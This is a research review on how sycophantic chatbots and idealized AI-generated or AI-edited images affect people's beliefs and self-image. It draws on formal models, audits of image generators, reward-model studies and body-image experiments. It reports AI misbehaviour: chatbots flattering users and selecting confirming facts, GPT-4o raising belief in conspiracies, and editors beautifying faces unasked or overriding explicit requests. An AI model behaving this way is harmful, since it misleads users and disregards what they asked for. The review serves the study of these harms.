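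In this model, strong outside evidence can still bring the user back, but it works better against a bot that invents things than against one that selects facts, because the selected facts change with the user's belief and add to the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing a bot by starting several separate conversations with slightly different leanings and checking whether its evidence conflicts. The baker could tell one chat that she is inclined to resign and another that she is inclined to stay. In a related model by Gallacher, summarized in *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the bot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. The parameters in these equations are assumptions, so the equations show that a tipping point is possible but not where it lies for real people.

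An experiment confirms that mostly true claims can mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot GPT-4o argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. When GPT-4o argued in favour, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale under its ordinary settings, and by 4.55 points when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments.

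Despite this instruction, about 6% of the chatbot's claims were false. But even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot stressed suggestive facts and left out context. The same instruction hardly weakened the chatbot's arguments against the theories, which lowered belief by 11 points. Requiring true statements therefore gave the truth an advantage but did not make the chatbot harmless. Part of that advantage came from conversations in which the chatbot ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

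That chatbot was trying to persuade people, whereas the flatterer in the model only agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested ordinary chat and found no evidence that it made participants more confident in whichever view they already leaned toward. This counts against a strong effect in everyday use, but a spiral that takes dozens of rounds might not show up in a short conversation.

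### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give a shorter argument that agreeable evidence is useless. After seeing initial data *d*₀, a user gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks a guess *g* in proportion to these probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores her guess and replies with an example from the real world. After many examples, she will favour the hypothesis that predicts the real world best.

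A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example *d*₁ as if her guess were true. She treats it as ordinary evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, where the sum runs over all the hypotheses *k* that she considers:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *k*) *p*(*k* | *d*₀)

Her average belief after one example is the sum of this result over all possible examples, each weighted by its probability. The chatbot produces *d*₁ with probability Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *g*) *p*(*g* | *d*₀), summed over her possible guesses *g*. This sum is also the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel and leave *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The probabilities of all possible examples under *h* add up to 1, so her average belief is *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the same as before she asked.

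For example, suppose a user gives hypothesis A a 60% chance and hypothesis B a 40% chance, and an example fits the hypothesis it comes from with probability 3/5. The sycophantic chatbot has a 52% chance of giving her an example that fits A, which would raise her belief in A to about 69%, and a 48% chance of giving her one that fits B, which would lower it to 50%. Her average belief in A therefore stays at 60%. If B is true, an unbiased chatbot would give her an example that fits A only 40% of the time, and her average belief in A would fall to about 58%.

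Individual users change their minds and become more certain as the examples accumulate. The average probability they assign to A can stay at 60% only if about 60% of users end up nearly certain of A and 40% nearly certain of B. These shares are the same whichever hypothesis is true, so the users become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number game based on one by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. People often guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how it chose the sequences:

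| Source of the sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chatbot told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chatbot told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot that confirmed people's guesses had instructions to use only sequences that fitted the real rule. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits the rule but doesn't show that the guess is too narrow. Given random sequences of even numbers, the same person would soon see one that broke the guess.

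In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to use. The rule was found by 11.8% of this group, about twice the share with the default chatbot, although a gap of this size could be chance. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem. A developer who removed the compliments from the bakery answer but left the one-sided examples might not fix it.

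The contrast between random examples and the default chatbot is large, but the researchers had not specified that comparison in advance. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting the guess was not statistically significant. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the changes in confidence may be somewhat distorted. Most people who saw random examples didn't find the rule either, but they learned that their guess was doubtful. The task was also a game lasting about five minutes, and people might be more careful before resigning from a job.

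### The best of n

A flatterer selects what suits each user's opinion, so it can make users with different opinions disagree more. An image generator that favours attractive faces selects by general taste, so it shifts everyone's impression in the same direction. The truthful flatterer picks the more agreeable of two data points. Similarly, suppose a chatbot draws four bakeries at random and describes the most successful. If one in three bakeries survives for five years, the chatbot will describe a survivor 80% of the time.

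The calculation for faces is similar. As an illustration, suppose that attractiveness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that each face shown is the best of *n* random draws. The average face shown then lies *e*ₙ standard deviations above the true mean, where:

*e*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of people below *x*. The formula averages every value the best face could have, weighting each by the chance that one draw lands there and all the others fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral in a more general form, and a table from the University of Washington lists its values for small samples. The scores below assume a scale on which people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

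| *n* | Average shown, in standard deviations above the mean | Average score shown | Share of people below that score | Spread of the faces shown, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 60 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 94% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 99% | 0.43 |

Even mild selection has a large effect. If a system shows only the best of every four faces, the average face it shows is more attractive than about 85% of people's. The same figures apply to life stories, if one can score them by how well they turned out.

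A viewer who knows *n* and how much real faces vary can undo the bias. If the faces she sees average 65.4 and she knows that each is the best of ten, she subtracts 15.4 and gets the true mean of 50. If she doesn't know how much real faces vary, she can work it out from the faces shown, because the best of ten vary 0.59 times as much as ordinary faces. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives formulas that approximate the spread of the best of *n* for any *n* from 2 to 100 million.

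A viewer who expects selection may even learn more from a selected face than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that this happens when the variation is normally distributed, because the best draws vary less and so each indicates the mean more precisely. With some other distributions, such as the exponential, selection makes the viewer worse off. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025) considers a harder case, in which the person showing the best example wants to influence the viewer and cannot commit to a method in advance.

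The viewer rarely knows *n*. If she assumes that each face is the best of four when it is the best of a hundred, she subtracts 10 from an average of 75 and concludes that ordinary people score about 65. A generator may not have an *n*. Some systems produce several images and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, but those images are themselves generated and may already be idealized. A developer could still help viewers by publishing how far its typical face scores above the average real one.

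### When the viewer's beliefs are already right

Chandra and colleagues, like Batista and Griffiths, explain how agreement produces false or overconfident beliefs. Neither paper explains why a woman might feel worse after seeing the beach pictures even if she knows exactly how rare such bodies are. Chandra and colleagues also leave out some harms reported in real cases, such as withdrawal from friends and family.

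A simple reference-point formula describes comparison without any false belief:

*S* = *a* − *R*

Here *S* is satisfaction, *a* is the person's own level and *R* is the standard against which she judges herself. Suppose that she forms her standard partly from the true average *μ* and partly from the pictures she sees, and that the pictures have weight *w*, between 0 and 1. If each picture is the best of *n* and *σ* is the standard deviation in real life, then *R* = *μ* + *w* *e*ₙ *σ*, and:

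*S* = (*a* − *μ*) − *w* *e*ₙ *σ*

A woman of average attractiveness has a score of 50, and without the pictures her satisfaction is 0. If she sees pictures that are each the best of ten and gives them a weight of 0.3 in her standard, that standard rises to 54.6 and her satisfaction falls to −4.6. This happens even if she knows *μ*, *n* and *σ* exactly.

Telling her how the developer selected the pictures would help only if it lowered *w*, which experiments with labels can test. The formula also assumes that her own level, *a*, stays fixed. If an attractive picture inspires her and she rates herself more highly, *a* rises and may make up for the loss.

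For the man with the companion app, *a* could be his friends' patience and *R* the patience he has come to expect from a friend. An endlessly patient companion raises *R*. If he then calls his friends less and the friendships weaken, *a* also falls.

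## Audits of generated images and of the training signals behind them

Researchers use audits to measure how idealized the outputs of real systems are, since formulas alone can't show this. They send a system many fixed requests, score the resulting pictures and count how often each feature appears.

An audit's results depend on its prompts. Auditors favour short ones because these expose a model's defaults, but users often specify an age, a build or a mood, and the audits below do not weight their results by what people usually type. Scores also depend on the judgement of either people or software trained on people's ratings, and that software may match some tastes better than others. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) had 19 AI models judge photographs that people had already rated, and the models' verdicts on quality and appeal often came closest to those of university-educated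 women aged 22 to 25. Audits cannot show whether a slanted picture harms anyone, because that depends on who sees it and how they react, which only studies of viewers can establish.

### Athletes and ordinary bodies

Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026), in *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, describe an audit that they and two colleagues published in 2025. They used Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to generate 300 images of female and male bodies, female and male athletes, and an athlete of unspecified sex. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, 120 of the images came from the prompt "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" and its male equivalent, which mention neither sport nor looks.

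For each image, the researchers recorded apparent age and other demographic traits, body fat, muscularity, the type and fit of clothing, and how much of the body it left bare. They judged facial attractiveness by features such as neat and shiny hair, symmetry and clear skin. They also looked for signs of disability, such as mobility devices.

All the female figures were young, 87.5% were thin, and 87.5% wore revealing clothes. Of the male figures, 93.3% were young, 68.4% were lean and 54.2% were muscular. Athletes of both sexes were more uniform, with 98.4% lean and 93.4% muscular. When the prompt didn't specify the athlete's sex, 90% of the images showed a man. The University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) also reports that the female figures were more often blonde and facially attractive, while the male figures were more often shirtless,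 hairy and extremely muscular.

The researchers did not code a matching set of photographs, so these percentages alone don't show how far the images depart from life. Real athletes are usually lean, so a generator that draws them lean may be accurate. The omissions are better evidence. Most adult women in Canada are over 40, but the two neutral prompts produced no woman over 40. None of the 300 images showed wrinkles, baldness, a larger body or a visible disability. Thibodeau and colleagues point out that about 27% of Canadians over 15 have a disability. Many disabilities are invisible, but even if only one person in a hundred had a visible one, a random sample of 300 people would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

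*The ‘Ideal’ Body According to AI* compares athletes with non-athletes in 48 images from the same three generators. Its coders found high muscularity in 92% of the athletes and 38% of the non-athletes, but low or very low body fat in all of the athletes and about 96% of the non-athletes. Thinness, unlike muscularity, therefore seems to be a default for athletes and non-athletes alike. However, the study included only 24 images of non-athletes, and non-athletes varied more in size in the larger audit.

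### Prompts for beautiful and ugly features

A default can be harmless if users can easily get something else. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can by requesting particular flattering and unflattering features. They listed attributes such as eyes, skin and style, and had the language model GPT-4 suggest positive, negative and neutral adjectives for each. They combined these with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" to make 1,496 prompts. They began each prompt with a request for a full-length realistic photo, much as the journalists Tiku and Chen had done in a 2024 test for the Washington Post.

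The study used two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. F-Lite's developer advertises that it trained the model only on safe-for-work images. For every prompt, each generator made one picture from the prompt itself and another from a longer description that a language model wrote based on the prompt, for a total of 5,984 pictures. Sixty young women in Britain who use social media then rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each.

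In 74% of the ratings, raters judged the person shown to be between 18 and 34, far more than that group's share of British adults. They also assigned 86.5% of the people to the three lighter types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale of skin tone used in dermatology. That share might be close to the share in Britain, where most people are white, but it is far above the share worldwide. The raters agreed fairly well about skin and age, but much less about whether a picture looked as if it had a beauty filter (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which is the question closest to idealization.

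Dinkar and colleagues found mixed evidence for their expectation that the generators would resist unflattering features. Some requests for "a man with deep wrinkles" produced men without visible wrinkles, and the women "with narrow lips" arguably had full ones. Across all the ratings, however, pictures of women with negative features matched their prompts best. Unflattering requests also produced more sexualized pictures, which the team found more worrying. Flattering words did not reliably produce an ideal either. Raters found women from positive prompts less realistic than men from neutral ones, and some comparisons suggest that these women also looked more "exaggeratedly ugly".

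### Defaults in an older and a newer model

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 3.5 Medium and found signs that the newer version shows less realistic people, even though generators have become much better at photographic detail.

They asked each version for a "front photo" of an Asian, Black or White man or woman. Some prompts added one of ten adjectives, such as "attractive", "unattractive", "trustworthy" or "unhappy", and the neutral prompts added none. With 200 pictures for each combination, that made 13,200 per version and 26,400 in all. The team cropped the pictures to the face and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures that look similar. They then calculated how close each set of faces was to the faces that the same version had drawn for "attractive" and "unattractive":

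*L* = (average distance to the "unattractive" faces) − (average distance to the "attractive" faces)

A positive *L* means that a set of faces is closer to the attractive ones. In both versions, faces generated for "intelligent" or "trustworthy" tended to have a positive *L*, while those generated for the opposite words tended to have a negative one. This resembles the halo effect, people's tendency to assume that good-looking people have other good qualities.

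The neutral faces matter most because they show what users get when they say nothing about looks. In version 2.1, they were closer to the unattractive faces. In version 3.5, measured with the embedding method CLIP, neutral women had moved closer to the attractive faces, while neutral men had not. A related calculation with a second method, designed for face recognition, also showed a much stronger pull toward attractiveness for women than for men.

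The shift has two possible explanations, because each version supplies its own reference faces. Neutral women may have become prettier, or the newer version may draw a more extreme "unattractive" woman, which would leave neutral women closer to the "attractive" end by comparison. Other evidence in the paper supports the first explanation, at least in part. Age-estimating software judged the faces from version 3.5 to be younger, and fewer of the neutral women were shown without makeup. The paper's very small p-values are weaker evidence than they appear, since each comparison reuses the same 400 images in 40,000 pairs. Doh and colleagues also acknowledge that no human raters checked whether the "attractive" faces were attractive.

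They then tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. One program, InsightFace, recognized 83% of the neutral women from version 3.5 as women, but only 12% of the "unhappy" ones, who tended to look older and wear no makeup. Doh and colleagues conclude that women who depart from the ideal risk being misclassified by software. They may be right, but the generated faces don't belong to real people, so an answer counts as correct only if it matches the prompt. The generator may have drawn some unhappy women who look like men.

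### Editors that improve a face without being asked

The images in these audits don't depict specific people. An image editor, by contrast, starts from a photograph of a real person, often the user, and can idealize that person while carrying out some other request. Smith (2026) describes such a case in *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, a July 2026 article for Marie Claire UK. The edited picture came back with an "improved" face, which Smith laughed off before starting to see the original differently.

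Unrequested beautification seems to be a common fault. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) describes a tool that uses image-editing services to preview the results of cosmetic surgery. Its developers' main problem was "generic beautification", meaning smoother skin, whiter teeth and slightly larger eyes. They now add fixed instructions to every request that forbid airbrushing, ask for natural skin texture and limit the change to the shape of the face. Without these limits, a patient who asked to see a smaller nose might wrongly believe that the operation would also improve their skin, so an idealized picture in this setting comes close to deception.

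*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested six editors on changes to hair, accessories and pose, producing about a million edited faces. All six changed more than the instructions asked for, and the editors had particular trouble with older and dark-skinned men. Unrequested changes do not necessarily beautify a face, since they can also make it look worse.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that three recent editors, Step1X-Edit, Qwen-Edit and FLUX.2-dev, lightened the skin in 62 to 71% of the portraits they edited. The rate was 44% for White people, 54% for East Asian people, and 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people. Part of the effect may be general brightening, since the editors often lightened White people's skin too, and pale faces have less room to become paler. Brightening is less likely to explain why 14% of the edited Indian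 portraits appeared to show someone of a different race, compared with 1% of the White ones. Whether lighter skin counts as idealization depends on whose standard one applies, but the people in the photographs may care more that they no longer look like themselves.

Developers know that users want to look like themselves in edited images. In *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, Google promises that its editor will keep a person's look the same when it moves them to a new scene. Auditors could easily test such promises by requesting edits unrelated to the face, such as a new background, and asking strangers whether the original or edited face looks better.

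### What raters reward

A generator could favour attractive people for several reasons. Thibodeau told University Affairs that the systems learn and reproduce what is popular online and among their users, and that the resulting pictures go back onto the internet and are used in later training. Users also steer generators with "negative prompts", lists of things to avoid. Dinkar and colleagues did not use negative prompts themselves, but they found that one published with a popular model includes the word "ugly" and that the one suggested for F-Lite includes "disfigured face".

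The best-documented cause is the training signal. Mannering and colleagues traced it from people's choices between images, through the reward models trained on those choices, to the generators that developers tune with those models.

The study began by having 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces from best to worst. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity and quality, and the others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

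When comparing the two real photographs in a set, participants tended to rank the person they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was weaker under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028). Real photographs have no generation errors, so a rater who cares only about quality should have little reason to prefer the better-looking person. One weakness is that participants ranked the images before judging attractiveness, so they may have called a face attractive to be consistent with their ranking.

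### Leaderboards

Choices like these also decide which generators look best. On the website LMArena, users type a prompt, see pictures from two generators and pick one. The site turns the choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two competitors have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win this share of their matches:

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

The winner of each match gains points from the loser, and gains more when the win was unexpected.

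Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate matches between two teams, each with a starting rating of 1500. One team consisted of real photographs of people whom participants found less attractive (34 out of 100 on average), and the other of AI-generated faces they found more attractive (68). Over 10,000 simulated runs, the AI team finished at about 1562 and the real photographs at 1438. In this rating system, a 124-point lead corresponds to winning two matches in three.

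The second contest reversed the selection, pairing more attractive real people (attractiveness 64) with less attractive AI faces (54). The real photographs led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of matches. The attractiveness gap was 10 points, compared with 34 in the first contest, so the second was not an exact reversal. Even so, if participants had mainly rewarded realism, the photographs should have won both.

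The team built these contests to test whether looks could distort a ranking, and they caution that the results don't measure distortion on any existing leaderboard. People on LMArena ask for landscapes, logos and much else besides faces. But a developer who wants to rank higher on a leaderboard would have a reason to make the people in its images more attractive.

### Reward models

If raters favour attractive faces, a reward model trained on their choices should give those faces higher scores. To check, Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits and used software to vary 40 attributes, such as youth, makeup and nose width, one at a time. They scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with five reward models trained on human preferences and calculated how strongly each model's scores varied with each attribute.

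Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. At a correlation of 0.68, the strength of the edit accounts for about 46% of the variation in scores. Three of these models also gave lower scores to chubbier faces, and PickScore gave higher scores to younger ones. Two comparison models with no training on human preferences did not show the same pattern. Developers built several of the five from one of these, CLIP, so the higher scores for attractive faces probably came from the preference data.

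The fifth model, ImageReward, had a correlation of only 0.30, which disappeared when each picture came with a detailed caption. The instructions to its raters put the least emphasis on personal taste.

Editing software may change more than intended, and an edit toward "attractive" may also produce a cleaner picture. The team therefore repeated the test on two sets of real photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five whose training included real images. The correlation was weaker, at 0.35 in both sets, but attractiveness was still the best predictor of the score among the 40 attributes.

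Reward models' bias toward attractive faces can outweigh visible flaws. In one example, the old generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew an "attractive" face with misshapen irises and odd teeth, and the much newer GPT-Image-2 drew an "unattractive" version of the same face with no obvious errors. Four reward models, given only the description that each picture was a photo of a face, all scored the flawed one higher.

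### Steering a generator

A biased score matters most when developers use it to change what a generator produces. Mannering and colleagues tested this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A generator turns random noise into a picture, and they used a technique called ReNO to adjust that noise step by step so that the picture would score higher on a reward model. Their reward model, HPSv2.1, takes both the prompt and the picture as input, so pictures that fit the prompt should score higher.

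To measure the outcome, they trained separate software to predict, from 0 to 1, how attractive people would find a face. Before steering, 5,000 faces from the generator PixArt-α averaged 0.15, which matched the prompt. After 20 steps, the average was 0.87. The pictures now showed the opposite of what the prompt asked for, yet the reward score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

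The predictor agrees with human labels on only 81% of new photographs, so its rating of any single face is unreliable. Random errors of that kind could hardly produce a rise of 0.72 across thousands of pictures. Steering may also smooth skin and soften light, and the predictor may score those effects as beauty. But the faces changed in other ways too. In a smaller test with three prompts and 300 pictures, different software classified 61 faces as having changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

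Steering pushes each picture hard toward a high score, which may exaggerate the effects of ordinary training. The team therefore also retrained two older generators with reward models for three rounds. Predicted attractiveness rose during training, and the faces became younger and more often female. Many current systems have had this type of training. In August 2026, 10 of the 18 generators with downloadable weights on LMArena's leaderboard had documented preference training, three had none, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

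Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was one of the three generators without preference training. This counts against blaming preference training alone, because that generator produced half of the youthful pictures in the audit by Dinkar and colleagues, and a smaller version of it produced the prettier neutral women that Doh and colleagues found. Doh and colleagues suspect the way developers select training pictures, since filtering for quality may also remove plain or old faces. Developers could test this by training the same generator on filtered and unfiltered collections and comparing the people in its pictures.

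### Pictures that are unpretty on purpose

The preference for pleasing images extends beyond faces. Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite them to include features that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, then used reward models to score both pictures against the rewritten caption. They used another AI model to determine which picture fitted that caption better, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters.

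The table sets these results beside the correlations with attractiveness that Mannering and colleagues measured in edited portraits.

| Model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Chose the picture that fitted the unpretty caption |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |

CLIP, which had no preference training, chose correctly 91% of the time, so the captions were not too hard to interpret. HPSv3 chose correctly less than half the time. The two columns measure different biases, and a model can have one without the other. PickScore strongly favours attractive faces but usually recognizes a picture that is meant to be ugly, so fixing one bias may not remove the other.

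Emotions showed a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues made pictures of happy people and edited them to look sad, afraid or angry. Given a caption that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture above the happy one in 44% of cases for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. DanceFlux, a generator tuned with HPSv2.1, could draw happy faces on request but usually failed at the negative emotions. The problem therefore extends from beauty to mood, and someone who asks for a picture of a tense family dinner may get a cheerful one.

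Human-made art also scored low. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images often reach 10 to 15. How its developers gathered their data may partly explain these scores. Nearly 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40, each had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers kept only pairs of images on which raters almost completely agreed. That last filter would have removed images that divide opinion, as unconventional ones do.

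Defenders of this training reply that most users want attractive pictures, so it is reasonable for a generator to supply them by default. Guo and colleagues accept that a default may follow the majority, but object when it overrides an explicit request. They also found that this conflict is avoidable, since Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image produced both conventionally good pictures and deliberately unpleasant ones. Among the versions of the generator Flux, the one that best followed requests for unattractive pictures had been tuned to its developers' own taste, partly to avoid the typical AI look. However, a generator that obeys unusual requests can still have idealized defaults.

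### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that don't, they adjust the score *S* of each picture according to the predicted attractiveness *A* of the face:

*Ŝ* = *S* + *β*₀*A* + *β*₁

The two constants are chosen to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*S* − *Ŝ*‖² + *λ* *I*(*A*; *Ŝ*)

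The first term grows as the new scores move away from the old ones, which protects whatever useful information the old scores contain. In the second term, *I* is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score. It is zero when knowing how attractive a face is would not help predict its score. *λ* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Suppose the calculation gives *β*₀ = −2 and *β*₁ = 1. A picture with a score of 10 and a very attractive face (*A* = 0.9) drops to 9.2. A picture with a score of 9.5 and a plain face (*A* = 0.3) rises to 9.9 and overtakes it.

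The team tested the correction on the four reward models with the strongest bias. They generated 10,000 pictures with each of five generators, using 1,000 to set the constants and the other 9,000 for the test. Correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Even the uncorrected values were well below those for the edited portraits, because ordinary pictures differ in many ways besides the attractiveness of a face.

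This correction takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the reward model. But the team tested it only on the scores of finished pictures and did not use the corrected scores to train or steer a generator, so its effect on the faces people see is unknown. The constants also differ between generators and may change as a generator trains, so a developer might have to keep recalculating them. The correction relies on software that predicts attractiveness, so it inherits that software's biases. Even a perfect correction would only stop the scores from favouring attractive faces. It would not push a generator that had already learned to draw such faces from its training pictures back toward ordinary ones.

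Mannering and colleagues put more hope in changing how developers collect the preferences. Asking about fidelity reduced the bias in their study, and ImageReward, the least biased of the five models, was trained on rankings from people who first had to describe each image and rate it on several counts. Those extra steps may have made raters slow down and look at the picture rather than the person in it. But ImageReward's developers also worded their instructions differently, so finding out which of these differences explains the lower bias would take an experiment that varies them one at a time.

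## Experiments with idealized images of others and of oneself

Long before image generators existed, psychologists ran dozens of experiments on whether idealized pictures from magazines, television and social media make viewers feel worse. Their results are still the best evidence on the question.

In a typical experiment, young women rate how satisfied they are with their bodies by marking a point on a line. The researchers then randomly assign them to look at either pictures of thin or athletic women or something else, often travel photographs. After a few minutes, they all rate their satisfaction again. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, the pictures are the likely cause if one group ends up clearly less satisfied.

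### How large the average effect is

*The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (2002), a meta-analysis by Groesz and colleagues, averaged the results of 25 experiments. Women felt worse about their bodies after seeing thin models than after seeing average-sized or larger ones. *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* (2008), a meta-analysis by Grabe, Ward and Hyde, combined 77 experiments and surveys. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.28 for body dissatisfaction, 0.39 for internalization of the thin ideal and 0.30 for eating behaviours and beliefs, all in the harmful direction.

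A later meta-analysis, by Ferguson, found less. It put the average correlation between thin-ideal media and body dissatisfaction at only 0.07, rising to 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied. For two groups of equal size, this formula converts a correlation *r* into *d*:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

Ferguson's average is therefore equivalent to a *d* of about 0.14, and his figure for dissatisfied women to about 0.54. Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues looked only at controlled laboratory studies in *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique on Eating Disorder Symptoms*. They described the effects on body image and on symptoms of eating disorders as small to moderate, and called for research on how media exposure affects those symptoms over time.

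The reviewers' estimates differ little in practice. If *d* is 0.28, there is a 58% chance that a random woman who saw the ideal bodies is more dissatisfied than a random woman who didn't. If *d* is 0.14, the chance is 54%. Either way, most women react little to a few pictures. More importantly, some women react much more strongly than others.

Newer experiments, which mostly use pictures from Instagram and similar sites, tend to report clearer effects. Researchers published more than 40 between 2012 and 2020, and in most, young women became less satisfied with their appearance after seeing pictures of thin or attractive people. Several tested "fitspiration", pictures and slogans that are meant to inspire exercise and usually feature lean, toned bodies. Valerie Gruest, a former Olympic swimmer who studies body image, and Walter combined 26 studies of fitspiration in a 2026 meta-analysis. Gruest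 told Allison Parshall in Scientific American's *An Olympian scientist explains why online fitness content can be dangerous* that the content led people to compare themselves with those shown, worsened their view of themselves and reduced positive feelings. It also made them more motivated to diet and exercise. Gruest doesn't count that as a benefit, because the content promotes a particular look rather than health, and even she found that look hard to achieve as an elite athlete.

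*Fitspiration images harm body image, while body positive content benefits both women and men* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes one of the larger experiments, in which Rodgers, Paxton and Wertheim showed ten posts each to 509 women and 489 men aged 18 to 25. Both sexes were less satisfied with their appearance after fitspiration images than after travel images.

But *Inspiration for Perspiration?* describes two experiments, with 213 and 375 young women, in which fitspiration images of either athletic or very muscular women did not change how satisfied participants were with their bodies, compared with travel photographs. In the larger experiment, however, the very muscular images made participants with little appreciation for their own bodies less confident that they could control their shape.

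### Why the results differ

What these experiments show depends partly on what the comparison group sees. Bould, Carnegie and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes*, point out that all but five of the studies in the 2008 meta-analysis either had no control group or compared thin models with neutral images. If women feel worse after seeing a model than after seeing a landscape, the cause could be her thinness, her beauty, her expensive clothes or the presence of another woman.

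To isolate body size, Bould and colleagues took photographs of ten women of ordinary weight from a university collection and digitally narrowed or widened their bodies. Each participant spent 15 minutes on a memory task that used one set of pictures (narrowed, original or widened), then looked at herself in a full-length mirror. The first study had 90 women of healthy weight. The second had 91 women who were unusually dissatisfied with their bodies, most of whom returned the next day. The table gives participants' average satisfaction with their own size, from 0 to 10.

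| Bodies in the pictures | First study, before | First study, after | Dissatisfied women, before | Dissatisfied women, after | Dissatisfied women, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed | 5.60 | 5.77 | 3.72 | 3.81 | 3.54 |
| Original | 4.77 | 5.65 | 3.85 | 4.32 | 3.73 |
| Widened | 5.48 | 5.96 | 4.20 | 5.25 | 4.63 |

In both studies, the differences between groups were larger than chance would easily explain. They arose because women became more satisfied after seeing ordinary or larger bodies, not because those who saw narrowed bodies became less satisfied. Bould and colleagues suspect that women already see so many thin bodies in the media that another fifteen minutes makes little difference. In the reference-point formula from the section on formal models, the women's standard *R* would already be close to the ideal, so thin pictures could hardly raise it, while ordinary ones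 could lower it.

If that is right, an image generator that shows a thin young woman by default may do little new harm to someone who already sees such women all day, but a generator with more ordinary defaults might help her. An experiment that used only thin bodies and landscapes would not detect this benefit. The participants also rated the original women as slightly heavy, although the women's weight was in the middle of the healthy range, which suggests that the participants' sense of what is normal had already shifted.

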